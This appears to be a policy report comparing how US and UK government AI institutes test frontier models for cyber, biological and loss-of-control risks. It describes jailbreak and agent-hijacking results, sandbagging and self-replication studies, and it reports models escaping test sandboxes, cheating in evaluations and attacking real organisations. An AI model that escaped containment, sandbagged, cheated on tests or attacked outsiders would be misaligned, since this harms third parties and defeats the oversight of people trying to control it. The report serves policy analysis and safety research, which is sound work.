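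A year later, the center ran into trouble again, amid reports that it had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, responded in a letter dated June 26, asking the White House to let the center carry on and to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His reasons were largely commercial. He argued that published findings help other researchers and that the center's work on DeepSeek helps American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also called its staff a "trusted resource" for leading AI companies.

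Industry's goodwill did therefore produce a defender for the center, but Budd did not mention biological or chemical weapons, and the center could satisfy everything he said about competitiveness without testing for either. The durability argument holds only if political support protects the center's dangerous-capability tests as well as its name, budget and product comparisons. The center may already have begun to lose its testing for cyberattack capabilities, since the June executive order gave the classified benchmarking to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. But it published its draft on measuring uplift in November, so it has not limited itself to product testing.

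### Face recognition, 2000 to 2019

The best historical evidence for this view comes from face recognition. By 2000 dozens of systems were on the market, and government agencies kept asking which ones would meet their needs. *FRVT 2000 Evaluation Report* (Blackburn, Bone and Phillips, 2000) describes the test that followed. The sponsors were the National Institute of Justice and two Defense Department bodies, a counterdrug office and the research agency DARPA. NIST's Patrick Grother supplied software tools. Vendors had to compare each of 13,872 images with all the others, more than 192 million comparisons in total.

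The authors wanted a tester who had no stake in which algorithm did best. They also denied having written a "Buyer's Guide," because the best system depended on the job. But the test existed because buyers, mostly public agencies, wanted to compare products.

The USA PATRIOT Act then required NIST to measure the accuracy of such technologies. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2002* describes a much larger test that also covered sex and age. The third row of the table comes from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the study that made the program famous.

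| Test | Images | People | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 13,872 | 1,196 | none |
| 2002 | 121,589 | 37,437 | sex, age |
| 2019 | 18.27 million | 8.49 million | sex, age, race or country of birth |

A face recognition algorithm gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person, and a false positive is a match between pictures of two different people. The false positive rate is the share of different-person pairs that the algorithm matches. Most operators use one threshold for everybody, so a setting that wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 in one group could wrongly match one in 1,000 in another. Most academic studies had hidden this effect by holding the false positive rate constant and letting the threshold vary.

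Grother and colleagues tested 189 mostly commercial face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on four government collections of mugshots, immigration application photographs, visa photographs and border-crossing photographs. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On the immigration photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data mattered. In one-to-one matching, women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

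The timing owed a lot to critics. Georgetown researchers had written about bias in police use of face recognition, and two MIT studies had found high error rates for Black women, though in software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task from face recognition. NIST could supply direct evidence about the products in dispute, and both sides used it. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology think tank ITIF, stressed that the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had "undetectable" differences between groups. That was true of some algorithms, and readers could see which ones from NIST's results for each algorithm.

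Several things made the reuse possible. Developers had already submitted their algorithms for commercial reasons and agreed to let NIST publish the results. The photographs were also labeled. NIST (2019) had adopted a new mugshot collection for its routine reports partly because the identities were more reliable and the pictures covered 17 years, which helped in studying how aging affects accuracy. The police records included race and sex, so NIST could break down the results by both. Grother, who had helped with the test in 2000, led the 2019 study.

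The most important reason also makes the case hard to extend to catastrophic risk. The harm was already part of what NIST measured, so the researchers could find it by dividing the errors by group. No breakdown of a model's math scores would show whether it helps with nerve agents. Testing for that requires new questions, new experts and usually a new kind of permission.

### Radium, 1913 to 1941

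One counterexample is NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, which began setting standards for radium in 1913. Coursey (2022), in *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*, notes that radium cost about $100,000 a gram when gold cost 66 cents, so buyers badly wanted to know how much they were getting. In the year to June 1920, the bureau performed more than 1,400 calibrations.

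The bureau's staff knew radium was dangerous. The head of the radium section had burned his hands, and from 1922 the Public Health Service spent 18 months monitoring the section's workers. Meanwhile, young women in New Jersey were painting watch dials with radium paint and shaping the brushes with their lips. Ignorance was partly to blame for what followed, because scientists were slow to see that swallowed radium would settle in the bones. By 1925 the medical examiner had traced illnesses and deaths to the radium, and in 1927 five of the women sued.

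In 1927, doctors found 48.4 micrograms of radium in the body of one dial painter. The bureau published its first handbook on radium protection in 1934. In 1941, after a Navy captain pressed it to take charge, it published a handbook on luminous paint that set a limit of 0.1 micrograms of radium in the body. Coursey points out that the radium section had been absorbed into a larger group, leaving no chief who could direct staff toward new uses of their work. The leading physicists in the field could have improved the tests for radium poisoning earlier, but they had other priorities, including cosmic rays and industry contracts.

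The bureau's commercial work did help in the end, but it took a lawsuit and a former employee to transfer the skills. Elizabeth Hughes had calibrated radium at the bureau before leaving in 1920 for the company that made the paint. In 1927 she tested the five women's breath for radon, and the next year she testified for them before the company settled. The bureau also calibrated instruments for the Public Health Service's study of dial painters.

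Boilers may be a similar case. According to a timeline by the National Board, an organization of boiler inspectors, the engineers' society ASME issued a code for boiler trials in 1884 but did not publish rules on construction and working pressure until 1915.

### Customers, experts and time

A measurement body can get used to answering its customers' questions. Grother and colleagues wrote that NIST had been giving developers figures on demographic differences since 2017, hoping they would fix the problem, but that a "prime incentive" for developers was to reduce false negatives overall. Defenders of the view can reply that a measurement body can change what developers compete on. NIST planned to publish results that would push developers toward equal false positive rates, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now summarizes both kinds of error by age, sex and race. This reply is good for face recognition,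 where fairer products are also easier to sell, but less convincing for dangerous capabilities, because a developer might have to make a model worse at legitimate chemistry to get a safer result.

Expert time is a more practical problem. A cyber specialist who spends a month ranking coding models can't spend that month testing for attacks. The usual reply is that ordinary projects train new people, as they did Hughes, although the paint company was the first employer to benefit from her training. Product tests are a reasonable place for beginners to learn if the center can keep adding staff, but if its headcount is fixed, every product test takes somebody away from risk work.

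The objection about time seems to me the hardest to answer. The 2019 report came 19 years after the first vendor test, and the first handbook came 21 years after the first radium standards. In both cases outsiders had to complain first, and in the radium case dial painters were already dying. A society can correct a watch factory after the first deaths, but it would be terrible to learn only from the first victims that a model helps people start pandemics.

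Supporters can answer that AI testing moves faster and that the two kinds of work can proceed together, as DualChem shows. But this answer weakens much of their original argument. If the government can commission a chemistry test today, it does not need to fund productivity benchmarks first, and funding them requires a different justification.

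## The view that security testing already measures catastrophic capabilities

People who hold this view think the government need not wait for product testing to mature. It has been testing frontier models for catastrophic capabilities since 2024, and it continued on national security grounds when "safety" fell out of favor in Washington. Chris Fall, who ran the Commerce Department's AI center in spring 2026, called independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications." Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called the center the "right institutional home" for the work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

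Security was part of the justification from the start. In November 2024 President Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that safe AI innovation was "not just an economic priority" but a matter of public safety and national security. The next administration talked much less about public safety but kept the national security argument and the interagency taskforce that Raimondo had launched that November.

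### The TRAINS taskforce

The Commerce Department announced the taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security, on November 20, 2024, two months before President Biden left office. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
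- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

The center chairs the group. By May 2026 the group had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST did not name the newcomers, and its March slides had listed only the founding members.

The taskforce covers radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. This is broader than the center's mandate, which names only cyber, biological and chemical risks. Hardly any of the taskforce's subjects concern selling software. The members agreed to develop test methods and benchmarks together, and to run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker.

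NIST has published only the outline of a joint test. A developer gives the center a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. The center's staff run the evaluation, and specialists from other agencies may take part or send comments through TRAINS. The center's agreements with developers allow testing in a classified setting if the test needs secret information. The center then passes the findings to security agencies for their own work and can share them confidentially with the developer, which may fix the product.

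*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that TRAINS had not disclosed its benchmarks. In its announcements, NIST also does not say who decides that a result is alarming or what happens next.

The center's staffing gives some idea of its priorities. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams. One tests chemical and biological capabilities, including the design of biological molecules, and another tests offensive hacking. A third, Frontier Assessment, works with developers on pre-release tests and also compares American models with foreign ones. The other three handle the security of AI agents, measurement in real workplaces, and partnerships. None of the six was hiring at the end of September 2026, which is unsurprising given that the center was still waiting for its 2027 funding.

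### How the center gets access

The center signs memoranda of understanding with developers and uses different instruments with evaluators. According to NIST, the memoranda give the center privileged access to models before and after release, let the two sides exchange results in confidence, and waive the developer's terms of service so that testers may try to break the safeguards. Without the waiver, testers could not find out how easily a criminal might get around those safeguards.

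Evaluators such as METR, SecureBio, Scale AI and the research institute RAND sign research or data agreements instead. These agreements give the center private benchmarks and company data that help it track how AI is spreading, and they allow it to share its improved versions of benchmarks. A good biology test might use a model from OpenAI, questions from SecureBio and a judgment from a government biologist, and the center is one of the few places that could combine them.

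The center announced its first agreements with developers (Anthropic and OpenAI) in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

On May 5, 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model could exploit flaws in major operating systems, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to evaluations before release. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center also disclosed that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. This is probably the strongest evidence for the view, since it implies far more testing than the public has seen. But NIST did not say how many of the evaluations concerned weapons or cyberattacks, and it said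 the agreements were also meant to help it understand "the state of international AI competition."

Six days later the announcement had disappeared. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the link led first to an error message and then to the center's general website. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* cautioned that the deletion did not necessarily mean cancellation. It added that several federal officials had publicly questioned giving the government early access to models because that access could attract foreign spies.

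The center kept some of its access, since its July results include OpenAI and Anthropic models tested without their system-level safeguards. But neither company was part of the May announcement, so those results are not evidence about Google, Microsoft or xAI.

### Five assessments of Chinese models

The center published at least five assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, and these are the best public evidence of what it measures.

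For the first, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, testing their performance, cost, and resistance to two kinds of attack. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email, and the agent follows them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on American frontier models. In jailbreaking, a user words a request to get around a model's refusals. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded from the evaluation that "American AI dominates."

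In November 2025 CAISI assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in a similar but smaller study, published in December. It ran two cyber benchmarks, CVE-Bench and Cybench, along with others in software, science and mathematics. It also asked the model political questions and found it heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic.

The DeepSeek V4 Pro assessment of May 2026 dropped the political questions and the safeguards. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five domains and combined them with a statistical model from educational testing called item response theory. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

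p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The center estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

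The center used this scale to estimate that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. The center had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which makes it harder to accuse the center of choosing tests that DeepSeek would fail.

CAISI again tested safeguards when it assessed GLM-5.2 in July. It found that the model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious cyber purpose, but none of ten technical tasks that involved developing attacks on software. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison. It resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it.

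Later that month the center and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, this time only for cyber capabilities. The main benchmark in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control of the target with an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

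The testers also put Kimi K3 into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models managed six or seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once someone had given it initial access to their networks. They also noted that the simulation was easier to attack than a real network because it had no active defenders, it imposed no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it.

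The table sorts the main findings. A dash means that the center reported no such finding.

| Model and date of publication | General ability | Cyber | Chemical and biological | Safeguards | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Best US model solved over 20% more tasks | – | Best DeepSeek model answered 94% of malicious requests after a jailbreak; US models 8% | Four times as many party narratives as US models |
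| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0% on Cybench; GPT-5 73.5% | – | – | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months behind | 32% on hacking puzzles; GPT-5.5 71% | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released December 2025 | 21.4% on ExploitBench; Mythos Preview 57.2% | Refusals only | Refused openly malicious cyber requests but no attack-development tasks | – |
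| Kimi K3, July 2026 | – | 32% on ExploitBench; reached step 17 of 32 in the network on average, best US models 28.5 | – | Did not prevent attack tasks | – |

The scores are approximate. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment but 21.4% in the center's own report two weeks earlier. That difference does not change the ranking, but it is about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

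### Catastrophe or competition

All five assessments measured hacking ability, so they were more than product comparisons. Their emphasis also shifted over the ten months. Much of the first assessment covered cost, downloads and propaganda, while the last covered only cyberattacks.

In between, catastrophic capabilities were a small part of what the evaluations measured. One of the nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 tested hacking, and cyber counted for a fifth of the overall score. Two of the nine for GLM-5.2 tested hacking. Three others tested high-school mathematics, and every model in the comparison scored 95% or more on them, so they could barely rank the models, let alone reveal a danger. The headline result in both cases was which American model the Chinese one resembled. This comparison shows who is ahead, but it doesn't measure danger, since a model eight months behind can still be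 dangerous and a frontier model can be harmless.

Biology and chemistry are the biggest gap. The only biological test in the five assessments, for GLM-5.2, measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. A model that confidently gave useless advice would look as bad as one that gave a working method. None of the five reported whether a model could actually help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. (Scale's DualChem gets closer for chemistry but is not part of this series.)

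Supporters can fairly answer that a government should not publish a ranking of the best models for making pathogens. The center says it runs chemical and biological tests, and it has a team for them. But the public evidence for the view is mostly about cyberattacks, and the rest of the case depends on trusting the center.

Even the cyber results do not show a catastrophic capability. Breaking into a small company's unmonitored network may do expensive damage, but shutting down a region's electricity is much harder. Still, the network test measures the ability to keep a long operation going without human help, which a large attack would need. It seems reasonable to count this as a real measurement of a dangerous capability, at a level below mass harm.

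### Why mostly Chinese models?

Critics of this view can point out that the five assessments are about Chinese companies, while the most capable models are American. If the center aimed to find catastrophic capabilities, it would probably publish most about the models most likely to have them.

One reply is that the White House's AI Action Plan called for the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models and did not call for the same with American ones. American developers hand over unreleased models in confidence and might stop if the results became public. But confidentiality did not always prevent publication. NIST lists two joint pre-release tests with the British institute from when the American center was still the AI Safety Institute and had announced agreements only with Anthropic and OpenAI.

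A better reply is that the Chinese models also matter for catastrophic risk, because anyone can download them. A terrorist using GPT-5.5 would have to get past OpenAI's safeguards and might leave a trail. If they ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own computers, they could remove its safeguards altogether, as the center warned. GLM-5.2 came out in June with cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Companies and agencies that defend networks can use this gap of about four months to estimate how long they have to prepare before hacking capabilities sold by an American company become free to download.

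The assessments also report results for American models as a comparison. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, well over twice GLM-5.2's score, and the best American models got through most of the simulated network. The center presents these numbers as an American lead, but on a test of attacking computers, a higher score also indicates greater danger. The American scores are therefore more informative than the Chinese ones about what frontier models can do to a computer network.

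Even these scores may be too low, because the center switched off the separate safeguards around the American models but not the refusals their developers had trained into them. Someone who stole a model and removed its refusals might get better results from it.

The center reportedly received an order in June to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, but it published both July assessments anyway. So it still publishes findings on Chinese models, while most of its work on unreleased American models is not public.

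### What "demonstrable" leaves out

The focus on "demonstrable risks" in the center's mandate matters most for loss of control, in which a future model might resist shutdown or pursue a goal nobody gave it. People who worry about loss of control consider it one of the main catastrophic risks, but neither the mandate nor the list of TRAINS domains includes it.

The omission follows from using national security as the reason for testing. Security agencies are used to dealing with enemies, and they mostly ask what a hostile person could do with a tool. A model that causes harm without a hostile user does not fit easily into the work of a weapons laboratory or a counterterrorism office.

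Defenders of the center can argue that some of its work comes close to measuring catastrophic capabilities. Its Agent Security team studies reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, and the center has published research on cheating in evaluations. The simulated network test measures how far a model gets on its own, and a model would need that independence to escape control. But people begin the test by telling the model to attack, so the test cannot show whether a model would do anything similar without being asked.

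According to a letter by Representative Ro Khanna for the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment in August during outside performance tests and reached the open internet. The researcher who reported the escape said that the model would follow a goal "by any means necessary." The official assessment a few weeks earlier had reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but it did not test whether the model would stay inside its test environment. After such an incident, the center could reasonably call escaping from a test a demonstrable risk and start measuring it under its existing mandate.

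### A dispute about who should write the tests

Some critics accept that the testing is real but do not want the government to design it. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argues that a standard set of tests would help the industry but should come from the free market. It also warns that compulsory testing before release could slow American developers and help some of them shut out open-source competitors.

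The center partly meets this objection because its agreements with developers are voluntary and it uses benchmarks from private evaluators. Private testers would have trouble doing the rest of its work because they ordinarily cannot consult classified information about weapons.

### Who runs the center

The view also depends on the center being stable enough to do the testing, and in 2026 its leadership kept changing. In April the AI researcher Collin Burns became its head and lost the job four days later. The White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites the Washington Post. At the time, the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

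Chris Fall took over within days. He had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration and then a vice president at the research nonprofit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. On July 20, three months later, the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna's letter instead cites public reporting that the White House had ousted both directors.

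Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, is now CAISI's acting director. He had led NIST for only three weeks when Fall left. The Commerce Department said in July that it expected to name a new CAISI director within weeks, but it doesn't seem to have made a permanent appointment.

The center kept publishing test results during the change in leadership, releasing its GLM-5.2 findings three days before the news of Fall's resignation and its Kimi K3 assessment three days after, so its output did not depend on its director. A permanent director matters more for tasks such as persuading a reluctant developer to hand over a model or objecting when the White House wants a result kept quiet. NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months* observed that the center had recently been on the sidelines of some of the administration's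 biggest decisions on AI.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the center about six months earlier, and a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the change. Under the plan, a worrying test result could reach the president's advisers within hours, but the officials would also work for people with a political interest in the results.

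## The view that risk measurement needs its own institute: the UK example

An agency with many jobs tends to put off the ones that nobody is asking for. People who hold the fourth view conclude that a government will measure catastrophic risk well only if it creates and funds a body for that purpose. CAISI has no money reserved for measuring dangerous capabilities, and security agencies focus mainly on hostile users, but a body with only this purpose should have neither problem.

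Almost all the evidence for this view comes from the UK. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call UK AISI "highly effective." They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with drawing technical talent into government. They also note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

### From taskforce to institute

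In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, with an initial £100 million. The investor Ian Hogarth became its chair in June, and by September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The government had first said the taskforce would help Britain build and adopt AI as well as make it safe, so the sole focus on safety that supporters admire came a little later.

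The AI Security Institute hired quickly. According to progress reports on its blog, it took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, including leaders from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) put the number at over 100 in its annual report for 2025 to 2026. By comparison, NIST has 93 AI positions of every kind, only some of them at CAISI.

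British civil-service pay would not attract many people from AI companies, so the institute supplements it with a "technical talent allowance." Its job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers between about £65,000 and £145,000 in total, and at the top level the allowance was larger than the salary. Frontier developers still pay much more, and the institute competes partly on the work, since few other employers can give researchers access to unreleased models from several rival companies. It also opened an office in San Francisco, where many of the people it wants to hire live.

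A dedicated institute can still lose its leaders. Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025, and by November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, who had helped build the research program as chief technology officer, left that full-time post at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These changes were much calmer than those at CAISI.

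### Access without legal power

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it can test models before release only by agreement. DSIT says AISI has such agreements with the major frontier developers.

The arrangement failed briefly in September 2026. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British testers until American authorities had finished with them. Anthropic had now failed to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Americans wanted US systems to be secure before partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

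The White House then reversed its position, after 17 days without access by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the news on October 12. The same day, Britain's AI minister confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the latest generation of models.

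The September episode suggests that UK AISI depends on the US government's goodwill at least as much as on the goodwill of companies, which is the usual complaint about it. A British law could not secure the US government's goodwill. Parliament could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, but a company under pressure from its own government might delay its British launch or break one of the two governments' rules.

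Supporters reply that the voluntary system has produced a lot. The institute has tested more than 30 models, and a company may show a cooperative tester things that it would go to court to keep from a regulator. The institute seems content with voluntary testing. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers." But in a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data.

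### What the institute studies

The government's budget plan gives UK AISI a single line with no breakdown by subject, so the institute's blog is the best rough guide to how it divides its effort. The blog published about 40 posts between February and late October 2026. Eight were mainly about cyber capabilities and two about biology. At least five were about things that models do without permission, such as cheating or sabotage. These counts are a biased measure of effort, because the institute has good reason not to publish biological results.

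The work on chemical and biological misuse covers both the models and the defenses around them. In October the institute reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models worked without much damage to their other abilities, but that further training might undo it. Another study examined whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting who may download such tools will offer little protection.

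In cyber, the institute tests individual hacking skills and whole attacks on simulated networks. It found that the length of the tasks models can finish alone doubles every few months, and that the doubling has become faster. It also found that in July 2026 the best freely downloadable models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The newer gap is roughly in line with the four months that CAISSI's results on GLM-5.2 implied.

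A third area is autonomy, or how far a model could act, spread or escape without human help. The institute built RepliBench to test the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, and SandboxEscapeBench to test whether a model can break out of the sealed environment where it is being tested. In one exercise, the institute put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside such an environment on its own research platform. The agent worked out which organization was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed some of the institute's recent activities.

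No American center has a published program comparable to the institute's work on deception. The institute studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and whether models would sabotage safety research if developers used them for it. It also varies details of a test environment to find out what prompts a model to act against its user's intentions.

The safeguards team attacks the protections that companies put around their models. In February 2026 it described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that produces "universal" jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. The institute also studies AI control, or how to use a model safely when nobody can be sure it is trustworthy.

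The institute's research on society covers persuasion, fraud, whether chatbots disclose that they are machines, and what people use AI agents for, which it studied by examining 177,000 agent tools. It has also run a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI speeds up office tasks. That study would fit into NIST's program for American industry, so even the institute that this view takes as its example does some commercial measurement.

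Finally, the institute funds outside research. Its largest grant program, the Alignment Project, funds work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 it announced its first 60 projects and a total fund of £27 million, an average of at most £450,000 a project. The money comes from a coalition of public bodies, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, so it is not all British public spending. Smaller programs include 20 grants on "systemic safety" and a £5 million Challenge Fund that offers up to £200,000 a project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

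This list covers a broader range of risks than TRAINS or CAISSI's mandate, mainly because it includes loss of control. Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry about the breadth and warn the institute against overstretching its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder, although it already funds research.

### What the tests have found

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its first public overview was the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AI capabilities can advance a lot in a year, so the report's capability figures are better read as a minimum.

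One of its studies measured uplift in biology by having people without expert training try to write laboratory protocols for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. Those with a language model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol as those with only the internet. The study comes much closer to measuring a catastrophic capability than anything in CAISI's five published assessments, because it tests what people manage to do and has a comparison group. Even with a feasible protocol, a novice would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill to produce the virus.

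RepliBench divided self-replication into four parts: getting money and computing power, stealing a model's weights, copying them to a new machine, and keeping the copy running. The institute wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five models on them in early 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 families when it had ten attempts at each task. It struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The later trends report put success rates on self-replication tests at about 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. These tests used simplified environments, and a model has to complete all four parts to replicate. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each part, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

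The report also found that some safeguards had improved. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. But they found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The added time will stop a casual criminal, but may make little difference to a government or a well-organized group.

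The best-designed propensity study concerned sandbagging, in which a model hides what it is able to do. If models can do this, every capability score in this section could be too low. The trends report found that models can sandbag when told to, a result that the law firm CMS passed on to its clients in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Earlier in December 2025, the institute had published the results of a game in which one team trained five models, some of which did badly on purpose under certain conditions. A second team, which did not know which ones, tried ten methods of finding them but could not do so reliably. Watching the models' outputs failed when a sandbagger imitated a weaker model convincingly. A little extra training on a correct example restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, which led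 to false alarms.

The game tested whether sandbagging could be detected, and the sandbagging was artificial. Better evidence of what models do spontaneously comes from the institute's July 2026 finding of cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and from an accident.

During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations." One model, Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software or services it relies on. The institute disclosed the incident, changed its security and investigated the model's behavior. It then built a simulation to look for the same behavior in other models. On September 28, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

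The incident is evidence both for and against a dedicated institute. A body with no interest in loss of control might have treated it as a security breach, whereas UK AISI turned it into a propensity test within weeks. But the experiment put outsiders at risk without their knowledge. For a time, UK AISI's containment was not as good as its science, as it needs to be at an agency that collects the most capable models, removes their protections and tells them to hack.

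### British and American spending compared

DSIT's (2025) research plans gave UK AISI £66 million for the financial year starting in April 2025 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to 2029/30. DSIT describes this as enough "to maintain current operations," but the budget would fall by 9% in 2026/27 and then stay flat for three years, so it would pay for less each year as prices rose.

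The table converts pounds at $1.33. It leaves out the money that Britain added in October 2026.

| Budget line | Amount | In dollars | What it pays for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2026/27 plan | £60 million | $80 million | Risk testing, safety research, tools, grants | Partners' contributions to grants; other British security agencies |
| CAISSI, 2026 maximum | $10 million | $10 million | Risk testing, comparisons with Chinese models, guidance, help with standards | NIST's other AI work; testers employed by partner agencies |
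| CAISSI, 2027 request | $27 million | $27 million | The same, with 34 more positions | The same |
| UK National Measurement System, 2026/27 plan | £131 million | $174 million | Britain's general measurement science | UK AISI |
| NIST laboratory programs, 2026 | $843.9 million | $843.9 million | General measurement science, and all of NIST's AI work | Buildings, earmarks, help for manufacturers |

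UK AISI has about eight times the budget of its closest counterpart, CAISI in the US. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, so relative to the economy the ratio is about 60 to one. If Congress grants CAISI's full 2027 budget request, UK AISI will still have about three times as much money.

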